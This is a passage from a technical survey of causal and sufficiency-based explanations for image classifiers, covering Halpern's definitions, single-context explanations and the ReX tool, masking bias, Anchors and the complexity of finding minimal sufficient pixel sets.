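For example, a classifier might take three binary pixels, p, q and r, and label 111, 100 and 011 positive and all other images negative. The image to explain is 111, and K contains only this image and the fully masked one, 000. Setting p to 1 gives 111 and 100, which are both positive, so {p} passes EX1(b), EX2 and EX3. But p is not part of any actual cause in 111. Changing p alone leaves the label positive, while changing q alone or r alone makes it negative, so any larger set that contains p is not minimal. Only EX1(a) excludes {p}. A minimal sufficient set found by testing pixels in just a few contexts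 may therefore contain no part of a cause.

### One vote or three

Before Chockler and Halpern's work, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues had used Halpern's theory to evaluate LIME and SHAP in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). For 200 cases in each tabular data set, they tried to change the prediction by altering only one highly ranked feature. In a data set on German credit applicants, altering any one of the three top-ranked features changed the prediction in at most half of the attempts, while altering the other 17 features nearly always changed it. That comparison favours the lower-ranked features because there were more of them. But even when a top feature was kept fixed, altering the others changed the prediction almost as often. The highest-ranked features were thus often neither necessary nor sufficient.

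Chockler and Halpern object to the definition behind these tests, in which Mothilal and colleagues replace EX1(a). The replacement requires that, in each context where the explanation and the label hold, some subset of the explanation is an actual cause by itself, without other facts added to complete it.

The two definitions differ in a vote where A, B and C can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. On Halpern's definition, A's vote explains the victory. It is sufficient in every context, and wherever A votes and the candidate wins, A's vote is part of the cause, which consists of all the votes cast. On the other definition, A's vote is not an explanation, because if A and C both vote, the cause is their two votes together and A's vote alone is not a cause. A pair of votes fails in the same way when the third person also votes. The only explanation is that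 all three voted, even though one vote would have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern think the same happens with photographs. A classifier might recognise a cat by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur. Under Halpern's definition, each of these regions is an explanation if K contains the original picture and all partly covered versions of it, and if each region is sufficient in all of those pictures. Under the definition of Mothilal and colleagues, only the three regions together are an explanation, because changing just one of them does not change the label.

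The two definitions disagree only when a label has such redundant support. In the four-pixel example, both accept {c, d} and {a, b, c}, because whenever all the pixels in either set are 1, changing just one of them can make the label negative.

The criticism also depends on how one reads the paper. Read literally, its formal definition of actual cause accepts a single vote as an explanation, because it lets other features take values they did not actually have. If we suppose that B and C abstained, A's vote decides the election and so counts as a cause. Mothilal and colleagues use this freedom in their own example, where all three features are 1 and the output is 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. They call each feature value an actual cause, although changing x₂ alone would leave the sum at 0.5 and the output at 1.

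Chockler and Halpern regard this freedom as an oversight. They point out that it makes no difference for but-for causes, on which Mothilal and colleagues concentrate. Their criticism is right about the but-for version, the version that the necessity tests measure.

### Whether pixels influence one another

Theorem 1 assumes causal independence, and Chockler and Halpern use a small model to show that SC2 can fail without it. B determines A through the equation A = B, and C is 1 if A or B is 1. Suppose all three are 1. Setting A to 1 guarantees that C is 1, so A = 1 satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4. But B = 1 is a cause by itself, since changing B to 0 also changes A and C to 0. A is therefore not part of any minimal cause, and SC2 fails.

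The rock-throwing example shows the same effect. If K contains all four combinations of throwing and not throwing, each throw alone is enough to shatter the bottle, so both would be explanations without the causal clause. The clause excludes Billy's throw, which is not part of any cause when both throw, and leaves Suzy's throw as an explanation.

Chockler and Halpern adapt the rock-throwing example to two coupled pixels. Each has its own power supply, but when the first pixel is on, it switches the second off. An image is "active" if either pixel is on. With power to both, the first pixel is on and the second is off, just as Suzy's rock hits the bottle and Billy's does not. Cutting the power to the first pixel turns on the second, so the image stays active. But masking the first pixel in a stored copy of the image leaves the second off, so the label changes. Existing tools would correctly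 identify the first pixel here, but only because the second is off in the image.

Chockler and Halpern adopt the independence assumption because it makes explanations much easier to compute, but they say it is generally untrue. For example, if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below should show an eye. They conclude that good explanations will need to account for such connections.

Two years later, Chockler and colleagues defended the assumption as an accurate description of images. A classifier works on data, not on the scene it represents. Masking a cat's ear in an image file does not change the pixels of its eye. The ear and eye appear together because of how cats and cameras work, so within the file they are only correlated. One of the test collections contains photographs partly covered by patches of random colour. These are still valid inputs, and the patches do not change any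 uncovered pixel.

This is a good defence if the question is how a classifier responds to altered files. In the coupled-pixel example, it means choosing the stored image over the device that produced it. It does not solve the problem that masking disrupts correlations the classifier may have learned.

Chockler and colleagues write that assuming independence might make the results inaccurate for concept bottleneck models and other models that claim to learn causes and not only correlations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to choose the label. The paper does not explain how the inaccuracy would arise. Masking one input pixel leaves the others unchanged in these models too, so this possible exception makes most sense if the explanation consists of concepts instead of pixels.

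### Explaining a model and guiding an action

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) explains why independence matters to people who want to act on an explanation. In one example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and people with savings of more than a million also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model trained on past applications could treat the box as sufficient for a loan. Citing the box may correctly explain the model's decision, but renting one would not help an applicant.

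Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency:

- Facts are weakly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome in every context, as long as nobody interferes with anything else.
- They are directly sufficient if they produce it whatever values the other variables take.
- They are strongly sufficient if they produce it as long as nobody interferes with certain named variables.

An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for a loan. They lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. But if an applicant hears this and spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the applicant does not get the loan. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. A strongly sufficient explanation would include the income, the deposit and the condition that the savings are left untouched.

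Beckers proves that the three kinds coincide when the input variables do not influence one another. For a classifier with independent pixels, all three amount to the guarantee in an abductive explanation. Beckers considers such independence rare in the world, and so considers any account that relies on it limited. This view is compatible with the defence by Chockler and colleagues, who are concerned with how a classifier labels an image file, while Beckers is concerned with explanations that guide action. A set of pixels can correctly explain the label on a medical scan without showing how a change in the patient would affect that label.

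### Rival definitions of cause

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful. In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book, Rosenberg and Glymour expect a theory to give clear answers in the cases it is meant for, without contradicting our most basic judgements about causality and responsibility, though they do not expect it to settle every case to everyone's satisfaction.

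What counts as a cause in the voting example depends on the definition. Halpern and Pearl's original (2001) and updated (2005) definitions let some variables take values they did not actually have, subject to further conditions. Under both, each vote is a cause by itself. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a complete cause under the two older ones. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also considers a definition based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under that definition a cause is always a single fact, so three votes cannot form one joint cause.

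Beckers reaches the same conclusion about votes with a different definition, first proposed in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). A fact is a cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and some other value of the same variable would not have guaranteed the outcome under the same or fewer conditions. Suppose that a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which save the building. The fire is sufficient for the building to survive as long as the sprinklers work. But it is not a cause, because without a fire the building would have survived even with broken sprinklers.

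For independent inputs, Beckers proves that the causes are the parts of minimal sufficient sets. In the four-pixel example, this makes each of a, b, c and d a cause by itself. Under Halpern's modified definition, only c is a cause by itself, while a and b are causes only in combination with d. The answer a user gets about which pixels caused the label therefore depends on the definition used.

The definition of explanation is less sensitive to the choice between definitions of cause. In their 2005 paper *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl point out that their definition of explanation could use another definition of cause, and so could EX1(a). If pixels are independent and K contains every image, then by Theorem 1 each abductive explanation contains part of a cause under the modified definition. That part is a complete cause under the two older definitions, and by Beckers's theorem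 every pixel in the explanation is a cause under his. All four definitions of cause therefore lead to the same explanations.

With fewer contexts, the definitions can give different results. In the three-pixel example, where K contains only 111 and 000, the 2001 definition allows q and r to be 0 when testing p. Changing p then changes the label, so p is a cause and {p} is an explanation. The updated definition, the modified one and Beckers's all rule it out.

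## Pixels that are sufficient when the rest is masked

The fewer contexts an explanation has to hold in, the smaller it can be. At the extreme, there is only one context, in which every pixel outside the explanation is set to a fixed masking value. The resulting explanations often cover only a few per cent of the picture, and a program can search for them in photographs without access to the network's internals. But they tell us much less about the classifier, because they only show how it labels a picture that is almost entirely masked.

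### A single context

Chockler and colleagues give each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if it has the masking value. The output O is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked picture the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise. In the context u₀, every pixel is masked. A set of pixels X is a single-context explanation if it meets two conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
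|---|---|---|
| EXIM1 | (M, u₀) ⊨ [X ← 1] (O = 1) | Restoring the pixels in X to the fully masked picture produces the original label. |
| EXIM2 | No strict subset of X satisfies EXIM1 | No smaller part of X would be enough. |

Checking EXIM1 takes only one run of the classifier. In the four-pixel example, the single-context explanations are {a, b} and {c, d}, because 1100 and 0011 are positive and no pixel is enough alone. The pair {c, d} is also an abductive explanation, but {a, b} is not, because revealing d along with a and b changes the label.

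If the fully masked picture already has the original label, the only single-context explanation is the empty set. Chockler and colleagues prove that, in all other cases, X is a single-context explanation exactly when masking its pixels is an actual cause, by Halpern's definition, of the fully masked picture's failure to get the original label.

This theorem is about the masked picture, so it does not show that the pixels in X caused the original picture's label. In the four-pixel example, {a, b} is not an actual cause of the positive label of 1111, because masking both pixels leaves 0011, which is still labeled positive.

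### When revealing more pixels changes the label

A classifier is monotonic if, when some pixels are enough to produce a label with the rest masked, revealing more of the original picture never changes that label.

Kelly and Chockler show in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that real image classifiers are not monotonic. In their example, the network ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. It gives the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels on a masked background, but adding a few more of the photograph's pixels (10 in the caption, 20 in the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

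Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a similar example with a vision transformer and a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle. The features LIME selected were enough for the model to predict the correct label, but adding three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), adding a single patch changes the label. If k of n features are visible, there are 2^(n−k) combinations of the hidden features that could be added, including none, which is far too many to check for a real picture.

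These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. To measure it for a given explanation, Jin and colleagues define the stability rate, which is the fraction of ways to add at most r features that leave the label unchanged. In the four-pixel example with r = 1, we can add nothing, c or d to {a, b}. Two of these three choices preserve the label, so the rate is 2/3. For {c, d} the rate is 1.

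The rate can be estimated by sampling, and the sample size needed does not depend on the number of features. By their formula, 150 random additions are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with at least 90% probability. However, the added features all come from the original picture, so even a rate of 1 does not show that the decision would hold on other backgrounds.

### From one context to all contexts

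Kelly and Chockler also define a version with several contexts. They replace the single masking value with a masking function, which can give each pixel a different value and can even take the values from another photograph. Different masking functions produce a set K of contexts. A set of pixels X is a multi-context explanation if it satisfies the following condition and no strict subset of X does:

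EXMC1: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← 1] (O = 1) for every context u in K.

As with Halpern's definition, these are exactly the abductive explanations if K contains every combination of pixel values. Restoring X in any context gives a picture that agrees with the original on X, and every such picture arises this way, because it is itself a context that restoring X leaves unchanged. EXMC1 is therefore equivalent to the guarantee in an abductive explanation, and the minimality condition is the same.

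The proof requires all pixel values, so it isn't enough for K to contain every partial masking with one colour unless each pixel has only two values, as in the four-pixel example.

Kelly and Chockler also compare single-context and multi-context explanations, but their Lemma 4.2 reverses the relation. It states that if K includes the fully masked picture, every multi-context explanation is a subset of some single-context explanation. The four-pixel example refutes this. If K contains all 16 inputs, {a, b, c} is a multi-context explanation, but neither of the single-context explanations, {a, b} and {c, d}, contains it.

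If K includes the fully masked picture, every multi-context explanation X contains a single-context explanation. X then satisfies EXIM1, so it has a minimal subset, possibly X itself, that satisfies EXIM1, and this subset is a single-context explanation.

The smallest single-context explanation therefore never has more pixels than the smallest multi-context one. Single-context explanations are small partly because they need to be sufficient in only one context. Chockler and colleagues prefer them because they think requiring sufficiency whatever the other pixels show gives much less intuitive results for images. That may be a good reason to show users the smaller sets, but it is not evidence that those sets describe the original decision.

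### Recognising a single-context explanation

Assuming that the classifier runs quickly, Chockler and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given set of pixels is a single-context explanation. The problem is in co-NP because there is always short evidence when a set is not an explanation. Either the set fails EXIM1 or some smaller set satisfies it, and one run of the classifier is enough to check either case. As explained above, this argument does not extend to abductive explanations.

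To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, they start from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula φ can ever be true. From a formula with n variables they build a classifier with n pixels. Its label is positive if φ is true or all pixels are 1, but not both. There are three cases:

- If φ is never true, only the picture with all pixels at 1 is positive, so the set of all n pixels is a single-context explanation of the positive label.
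- If φ is true when all pixels are 1, that picture is negative, so the full set fails EXIM1.
- If φ is true for some other combination of values, the pixels that are 1 in that combination form a smaller set that also produces the positive label, so the full set fails EXIM2.

The full set is therefore an explanation exactly when φ can never be true. A fast method for recognising single-context explanations would also quickly identify formulas that can never be true, and no fast method for doing that is known.

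The difficulty comes from non-monotonic classifiers. If a classifier is monotonic, one can check whether X is a minimal sufficient set by running the classifier on X and on X with each pixel removed in turn. If a smaller subset were enough, X would still be enough after losing any one pixel outside that subset. This shortcut can fail without monotonicity. Suppose a classifier has three pixels, p, q and r, and only 111 and 100 are positive. Masking any one pixel of 111 makes the label negative, even though p alone is enough.

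### How ReX searches for a small set

Because exact computation is so hard, ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, computes an approximate answer. It ranks the pixels by responsibility and then uses the ranking to build a sufficient set. A pixel's responsibility is higher when fewer other pixels are needed to form an explanation with it. If the smallest single-context explanation that contains a pixel has m pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/m. If no explanation contains it, its responsibility is 0.

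ReX estimates responsibility for whole regions and then divides the regions further:

1. It splits the picture into four random regions.
2. It tests the 15 combinations in which at least one region is visible and the rest are masked. One of these is the original picture, so only 14 need a new run.
3. It gives each region a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be visible with it to produce the label. A region that is enough by itself gets 1, and two regions that are only enough together get 1/2 each.
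4. It takes the smallest combination that produced the label and splits its regions into four again. If the combination has two regions, ReX keeps one fully visible while it refines the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops refining when a region has fewer than 10 pixels or all four regions have the same responsibility.
6. It repeats the process from 20 random starting partitions, spreads each region's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and averages the results.
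7. It starts again from a fully masked picture and restores the pixels one by one, beginning with the highest responsibility, until the original label returns.

The printed algorithm instead defines k as the number of masked regions, but this definition does not give the values of 1 and 1/2 in the paper's examples.

The search assumes that the pixels with the most responsibility lie in the regions with the most responsibility. This assumption could fail if an important pixel were surrounded by unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept this possibility, especially in pictures designed to mislead a classifier, but report that they do not encounter it in practice.

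The last step, called extraction, always returns a sufficient set, but it may not be minimal. In the four-pixel example, every pixel has a responsibility of 1/2, so the ranking is a tie and any order is possible. With an order that begins a, d, c, extraction goes as follows:

| Pixels restored | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1000 | negative |
| a, d | 1001 | negative |
| a, d, c | 1011 | positive |

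The result is {a, c, d}, although {c, d} is enough. If b comes third instead of c, the input 1101 is still negative, and extraction returns all four pixels. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 give a minimal pair, 12 give three pixels and 4 give all four.

An added step that tries to remove each pixel in turn would reduce {a, c, d} to {c, d}. But it would not guarantee a minimal set for every classifier, as the example with p, q and r shows. Chockler and colleagues write that ReX's explanations are very close to minimal on real images, and they cite the small average size. However, the average size does not show how much smaller a minimal set would be.

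The number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, n. If ReX splits regions into four all the way down to single pixels, it makes about n/3 splits for each starting partition. Each split takes at most 15 runs, so 20 partitions take at most about 100n runs, and extraction adds at most n. This calculation assumes ReX refines each region only once per starting partition, which fits the default setting of following only the smallest successful combination.

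For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is about five million runs, but ReX usually stops much earlier. In the experiments, it took about 6 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, including about 4 seconds for the ranking. LIME also took about 4 seconds to produce a map, and RISE took about 10.

### How small the sets are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on four collections of pictures and three networks: ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. The table gives the average size of an explanation on ImageNet, as a percentage of the picture:

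| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6 | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

The other tools produce heat maps rather than sufficient sets, so the researchers ranked each map's pixels by score and applied ReX's own extraction step. The table measures how many of the top-ranked pixels are needed to restore the label when the rest are masked. ReX's ranking is designed for this task, whereas Integrated Gradients scores are meant to divide a difference in output among the pixels. The result is good evidence that ReX finds smaller sufficient sets, but not that the other maps fail at what they were designed to do.

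Grad-CAM's result on the transformer calls for particular caution, because applying the method to transformers requires choices that its original definition does not specify. Kelly and Chockler found a similar difference, with sufficient sets based on Grad-CAM averaging about 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465 on Swin-T, another transformer.

ReX does not score highest on every measure. The ECSSD collection includes human-drawn outlines of the main objects, and Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each explanation lay inside them. With ResNet50, the share was 62% for ReX, 65% for LIME and 67% for Grad-CAM. LIME also scored slightly higher than ReX on the transformer, and ReX came fourth on ConvNeXt. On the VOC2012 collection, however, ReX reached 64% with ResNet50, compared with 32% for the next best tool. These shares measure agreement with human expectations, so they are weak evidence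 of faithfulness.

On the transformer, LIME also had a better insertion score than ReX on all four collections, and ReX's deletion score on ImageNet ranked sixth of eight tools. The starfish argument could explain the deletion score, but not the insertion scores.

Another test used pictures partly covered by a patch that did not change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92% for the other tools. The paper describes the patches as black in one passage and randomly coloured in another. If the patches were the same colour as the mask, restoring a patch pixel would change nothing, which would make the test easier for tools that work by masking.

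A small set of pixels can also preserve the label while losing nearly all the confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. It gave the sufficient set alone the same label with a confidence of 0.04. The network chooses among 1,000 classes, so the top class can have a very low score. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define explanations that must keep a chosen share of the original confidence.

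### What different fillings leave behind

EXIM1 applies to one masking value, so another value can give a different explanation. Kelly and Chockler prove that their explanations pass the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, but only if the masking value shifts with the image. The proof does not show which masking value to choose, and the same problem arises with the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

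A good filling should remove the information in the masked pixels while keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 fillings, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels, and none did both. They measured the remaining information by the strength of the network's class scores. To measure how unusual a picture was, they compared the network's internal response to it with its responses to training pictures. Fillings that removed more information also made the pictures more unusual.

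A picture made entirely of filling may not be neutral. In the paper's tests of such pictures, a ResNet50 network confidently assigned a class for most fillings. If the network labels an all-filling picture "washbasin", then with that filling, the single-context explanation of every washbasin photograph is the empty set.

The choice of filling matters even in a simple model without any unusual behaviour. Suppose the output is the sum of w_i × x_i over all pixels. Replacing pixel i with 0 lowers the output by w_i × x_i, so a black pixel, whose value is already 0, appears to have no effect. Adding random noise with an average of 1/2 changes the output by w_i/2 on average, whatever the pixel's original value. Picard and colleagues use such linear models to show that the filling can determine which heat map gets the best score.

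*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes what several common fillings leave behind. Blurring removes fine detail but often preserves a region's average colour, and it can bring in colour from just outside the region. Black removes the colour too, unless the object is nearly black, so the paper also uses white. Random noise leaves visible static, but blurring the noise before inserting it can reduce this.

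Networks can also respond to the mask itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet pictures. As they removed more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original ones. They also ran LIME on the same network with eight masking colours. The features it ranked most important agreed between colours only slightly more than random selections would.

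The random masks show that most sets of visible pixels fail to keep the label, but ReX can still find a small set that keeps it on a masked background because it searches for one. The random masks also show that the label depends on the masking pattern as well as the visible pixels. The large difference in explanation size between ResNet50 and the vision transformer may therefore partly reflect how each network responds to masks, not only how much evidence it needs.

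Sridhar, Xue and Wong give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026). A vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. With such a network, a sufficient set for "tumor" may have to include irrelevant pixels just to reduce the amount of masking.

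### Generated backgrounds and corrected models

Image-generating models can fill masked regions with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for this approach because ordinary masks tend to create unrealistic pictures, which are less useful where plausibility is critical.

A generator can put back what the mask was supposed to remove. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a mask covered three rose hips but left small traces of them visible at its edge, and the generator used these traces to redraw the rose hips. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels hid the traces, and the generated content then matched the background more closely.

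Enlarging the mask does not help if the classifier relies on the background. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the mask covers the snow, the generator draws more snow. It may also draw snow where the mask covers the dog, which adds evidence for the label. Someone testing with these fillings could conclude that neither the dog nor the snow matters. The fillings must therefore look natural and also vary in whatever the classifier relies on.

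Picard and colleagues instead compute a filling for each network by searching for an image that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images similar to those the network was trained on. However, the search requires access to the network's internals, so it cannot be used on the black-box systems ReX is designed for.

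With vision transformers, one can avoid fillings by leaving patches out of the sequence they process. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer often kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were left out this way, and that its mistakes were usually related to that label. In medical experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, a similar change was less effective, reducing the measured bias only from 0.170 to 0.150 on one dataset. Their measure compares how often each label occurs with and without masking, and is 0 if the frequencies are the same.

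Another option is to change the model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches removed, which made its labels much less sensitive to masking. Sridhar and colleagues left the network as it was and corrected its class scores, z, with a linear formula, Wz + b. They chose W and b so that masked pictures tend to get the same labels as the originals. This often reduced the measured bias at least as much as retraining did.

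Retraining or correcting a model produces a different classifier. Pixels that are sufficient for the new classifier's label may not be sufficient for the original's, which is a problem when the goal is to explain a particular decision the original made.

The correction may also make some sets of pixels look sufficient when they are not. When a random mask hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable label for what remains visible. The bias measure counts this change of label as an error, and the correction is trained to restore the label "tumor". A model trained this way may therefore keep a label after the evidence for it is masked.

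### From the masked picture to the original decision

A single-context explanation shows that the classifier produces this label when these pixels appear against this background. Concluding that the same pixels explain the original decision requires assuming that they have a similar effect when the rest of the picture is visible.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this can fail. On the masked picture 1100, the label is positive because a and b are 1 and d is 0. In the original picture, d is 1, and the label is positive only because c and d are both 1. The pair {a, b} thus meets the definition of a single-context explanation through a rule that did not apply to the original picture.

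Nobody can rule out the same problem for a photograph by looking only at the masked version. An average ReX explanation on ResNet50 masks about 97% of the picture. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of an insertion score comes from pictures that are unusual for the network, at the stages when most of the picture is still filler. A good insertion score or a small sufficient set thus mainly describes how the network behaves on pictures unlike those it normally labels.

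This behaviour can still be informative. If the wheel of a bus on a black background is enough for the label "bus", the network can recognise a bus from its wheel. It may not have done so in the original photograph, where the windows and the road were also visible.

Testing the same pixels with several fillings would provide stronger evidence. If they preserve the label on black, on blurred backgrounds and on unrelated photographs, the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one mask. Kelly and Chockler's masking functions allow such tests, although their experiments used a constant value of 0. But a finite list of fillings can still miss one that changes the label. In the four-pixel example, {a, b} preserves the label for three of the four possible fillings of c and d, and only the filling with c at 0 and d at 1 shows that {a, b} does not guarantee the label.

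## Sufficiency with high probability

Masking with a fixed value tests only one way of filling in the pixels outside the explanation, while an exact guarantee fails if any filling changes the label. A compromise is to draw those pixels at random from a chosen distribution and require the label to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. This gives a definite claim that anyone can test by sampling. But the claim depends heavily on the distribution, and if nearly every picture has the same label, such as "no tumour", it can hold for almost any set of pixels.

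### The share of fillings that keep the label

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, call a set X of pixels δ-relevant if

P(κ(y) = κ(v), given that y_i = v_i for all pixels i in X) ≥ δ.

Here v is the picture to explain, κ is the function that assigns labels, and y is a random picture in which every pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If δ is 1, this is the exact guarantee of an abductive explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues relax it partly because exact explanations of photographs tend to cover much of the picture.

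For the four-pixel classifier, one can count the probabilities by hand:

| Pixels fixed at 1 | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| a, b or d alone | 1/2 |
| c alone | 5/8 |
| {a, b}, {a, c} or {b, c} | 3/4 |
| {a, d} or {b, d} | 1/2 |
| {c, d} | 1 |
| {a, b, d} | 1/2 |
| any other three pixels | 1 |

Fixing d as well as a and b lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. When d is free, it is 0 half of the time, and then a and b are enough to guarantee the label. When d is 1, the label depends on c alone. Fixing another pixel cannot break an exact guarantee, but it can lower the share of fillings that keep the label.

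The threshold determines which sets count as explanations:

| Threshold δ | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} |
| 0.6 | {c}, {a, b} |
| 0.7 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {c, d} |
| 0.8 | {c, d}, {a, b, c} |

Raising the threshold can change the number of explanations as well as their size. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 replaces {c} with three pairs that each contain c. The classifier does not determine which of these thresholds is right.

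### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known tool of this kind, which predates the theory. It explains a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that lists some features of the input. When these features are fixed and the others vary at random, the prediction must stay the same with probability at least τ, set to 0.95 in the paper. Among the rules that meet this condition, the preferred rule is the one with the largest coverage, the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. If pixels are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the rule that fixes the fewest pixels has the largest coverage.

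The search starts from the empty rule and adds one feature at a time. In the four-pixel example, c gives the best single-pixel rule, with a probability of 5/8, and adding d raises the probability to 1. The anchor is therefore {c, d}, and its coverage is 1/4. For a real classifier, the tool estimates each probability by sampling. It draws most of its samples for the candidates hardest to tell apart, and it keeps the ten best rules at each step so that one bad choice does not ruin the search. It accepts a rule once the samples show, with enough confidence, that the true probability is above τ. An anchor thus involves both the probability that the label stays the same under a random filling and the probability that the sampling test is right.

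For photographs, the features are superpixels, and the tool pastes another picture over every superpixel outside the rule. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the network Inception-v3 labelled a photograph "beagle". The anchor consisted of parts of the dog, and the network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when these parts appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. This is informative about the network, since a person would expect a beagle to have legs. But the researchers concede that the pasted pictures are quite unrealistic and that one cannot use them to compare explanations across images.

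Stating a claim of sufficiency seems to help users. In a study, 26 students predicted a model's output on new inputs, with the option to answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they were right in 93 to 100% of the cases they attempted, compared with 57.5 to 98.1% after one LIME explanation. But they attempted far fewer cases with anchors, between a quarter and just under half of the total. The tasks used two tables of personal data and questions about two photographs. For the photographs, the explanations highlighted words in the question, so the study does not show that people understand sets of pixels equally well.

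### Relevance as compression

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply the same idea to the class score. They borrow from the theory of data compression, which asks how much of a signal one must store to reconstruct it with a limited error. The stored part here is the set of fixed pixels S, and the error, or distortion, is

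D(S) = average of ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²,

where Φ is the class score, x is the original picture and y is the picture with random values outside S. The rate R(ε) is the smallest number of pixels that keeps the distortion at or below ε.

If the score is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, D(S) is half the probability that the label changes. In the four-pixel example, D(S) is 0 for {c, d}, 3/16 for {c} and 5/16 for the empty set. R(ε) is therefore 2 when ε is below 3/16, 1 when ε is at least 3/16 but below 5/16, and 0 when ε is 5/16 or more.

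With a continuous score, low distortion no longer means that the label is likely to stay the same. In a two-class network, a fall in the score from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label with a distortion of only 0.0002, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 keeps the label but has a distortion of 0.045.

To avoid searching through sets, Macdonald and colleagues give each pixel a relevance s_i between 0 and 1 and compute the scores as follows:

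1. They replace each pixel x_i with the mixture s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) n_i, where n_i is random noise. A relevance of 1 keeps the pixel and a relevance of 0 replaces it completely.
2. They calculate the mean and variance of every mixed pixel and pass them through the network layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed.
3. At the output, they obtain the distortion as ½ (Φ(x) − mean)² + ½ variance.
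4. They adjust the relevance scores by gradient descent to make the distortion plus λ times the sum of the scores as small as possible. A larger λ produces a sparser map.

The result is a heat map with a stated purpose, which most heat maps lack. But it is only an approximate solution, because the values inside a ReLU network are not normally distributed and gradient descent can stop at a suboptimal map. The reported results are better than those of established methods on two image collections, especially for small sets of pixels. The comparison used rate and distortion, which favours a method designed to optimise them.

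In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to any differentiable model and apply it to images, audio and simulations of urban environments. Despite the title, the method is not black-box as Chockler and colleagues define the term, because it optimises the mask by gradient descent and so requires the model's gradients.

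### Estimating a probability is easy, finding the smallest set is not

Relaxing the guarantee makes the smallest set harder to find, in theory. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether a δ-relevant set of at most k pixels exists. Solving a problem in PP means deciding whether more than half of all random choices lead to "yes". NP^PP covers the problems one could solve by guessing a candidate and checking it, if such majority questions could be answered in a single step. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, this class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the second level, where the exact version of the problem lies. Refuting a claim about a probability can require counting fillings, whereas one bad filling is enough to refute an exact guarantee.

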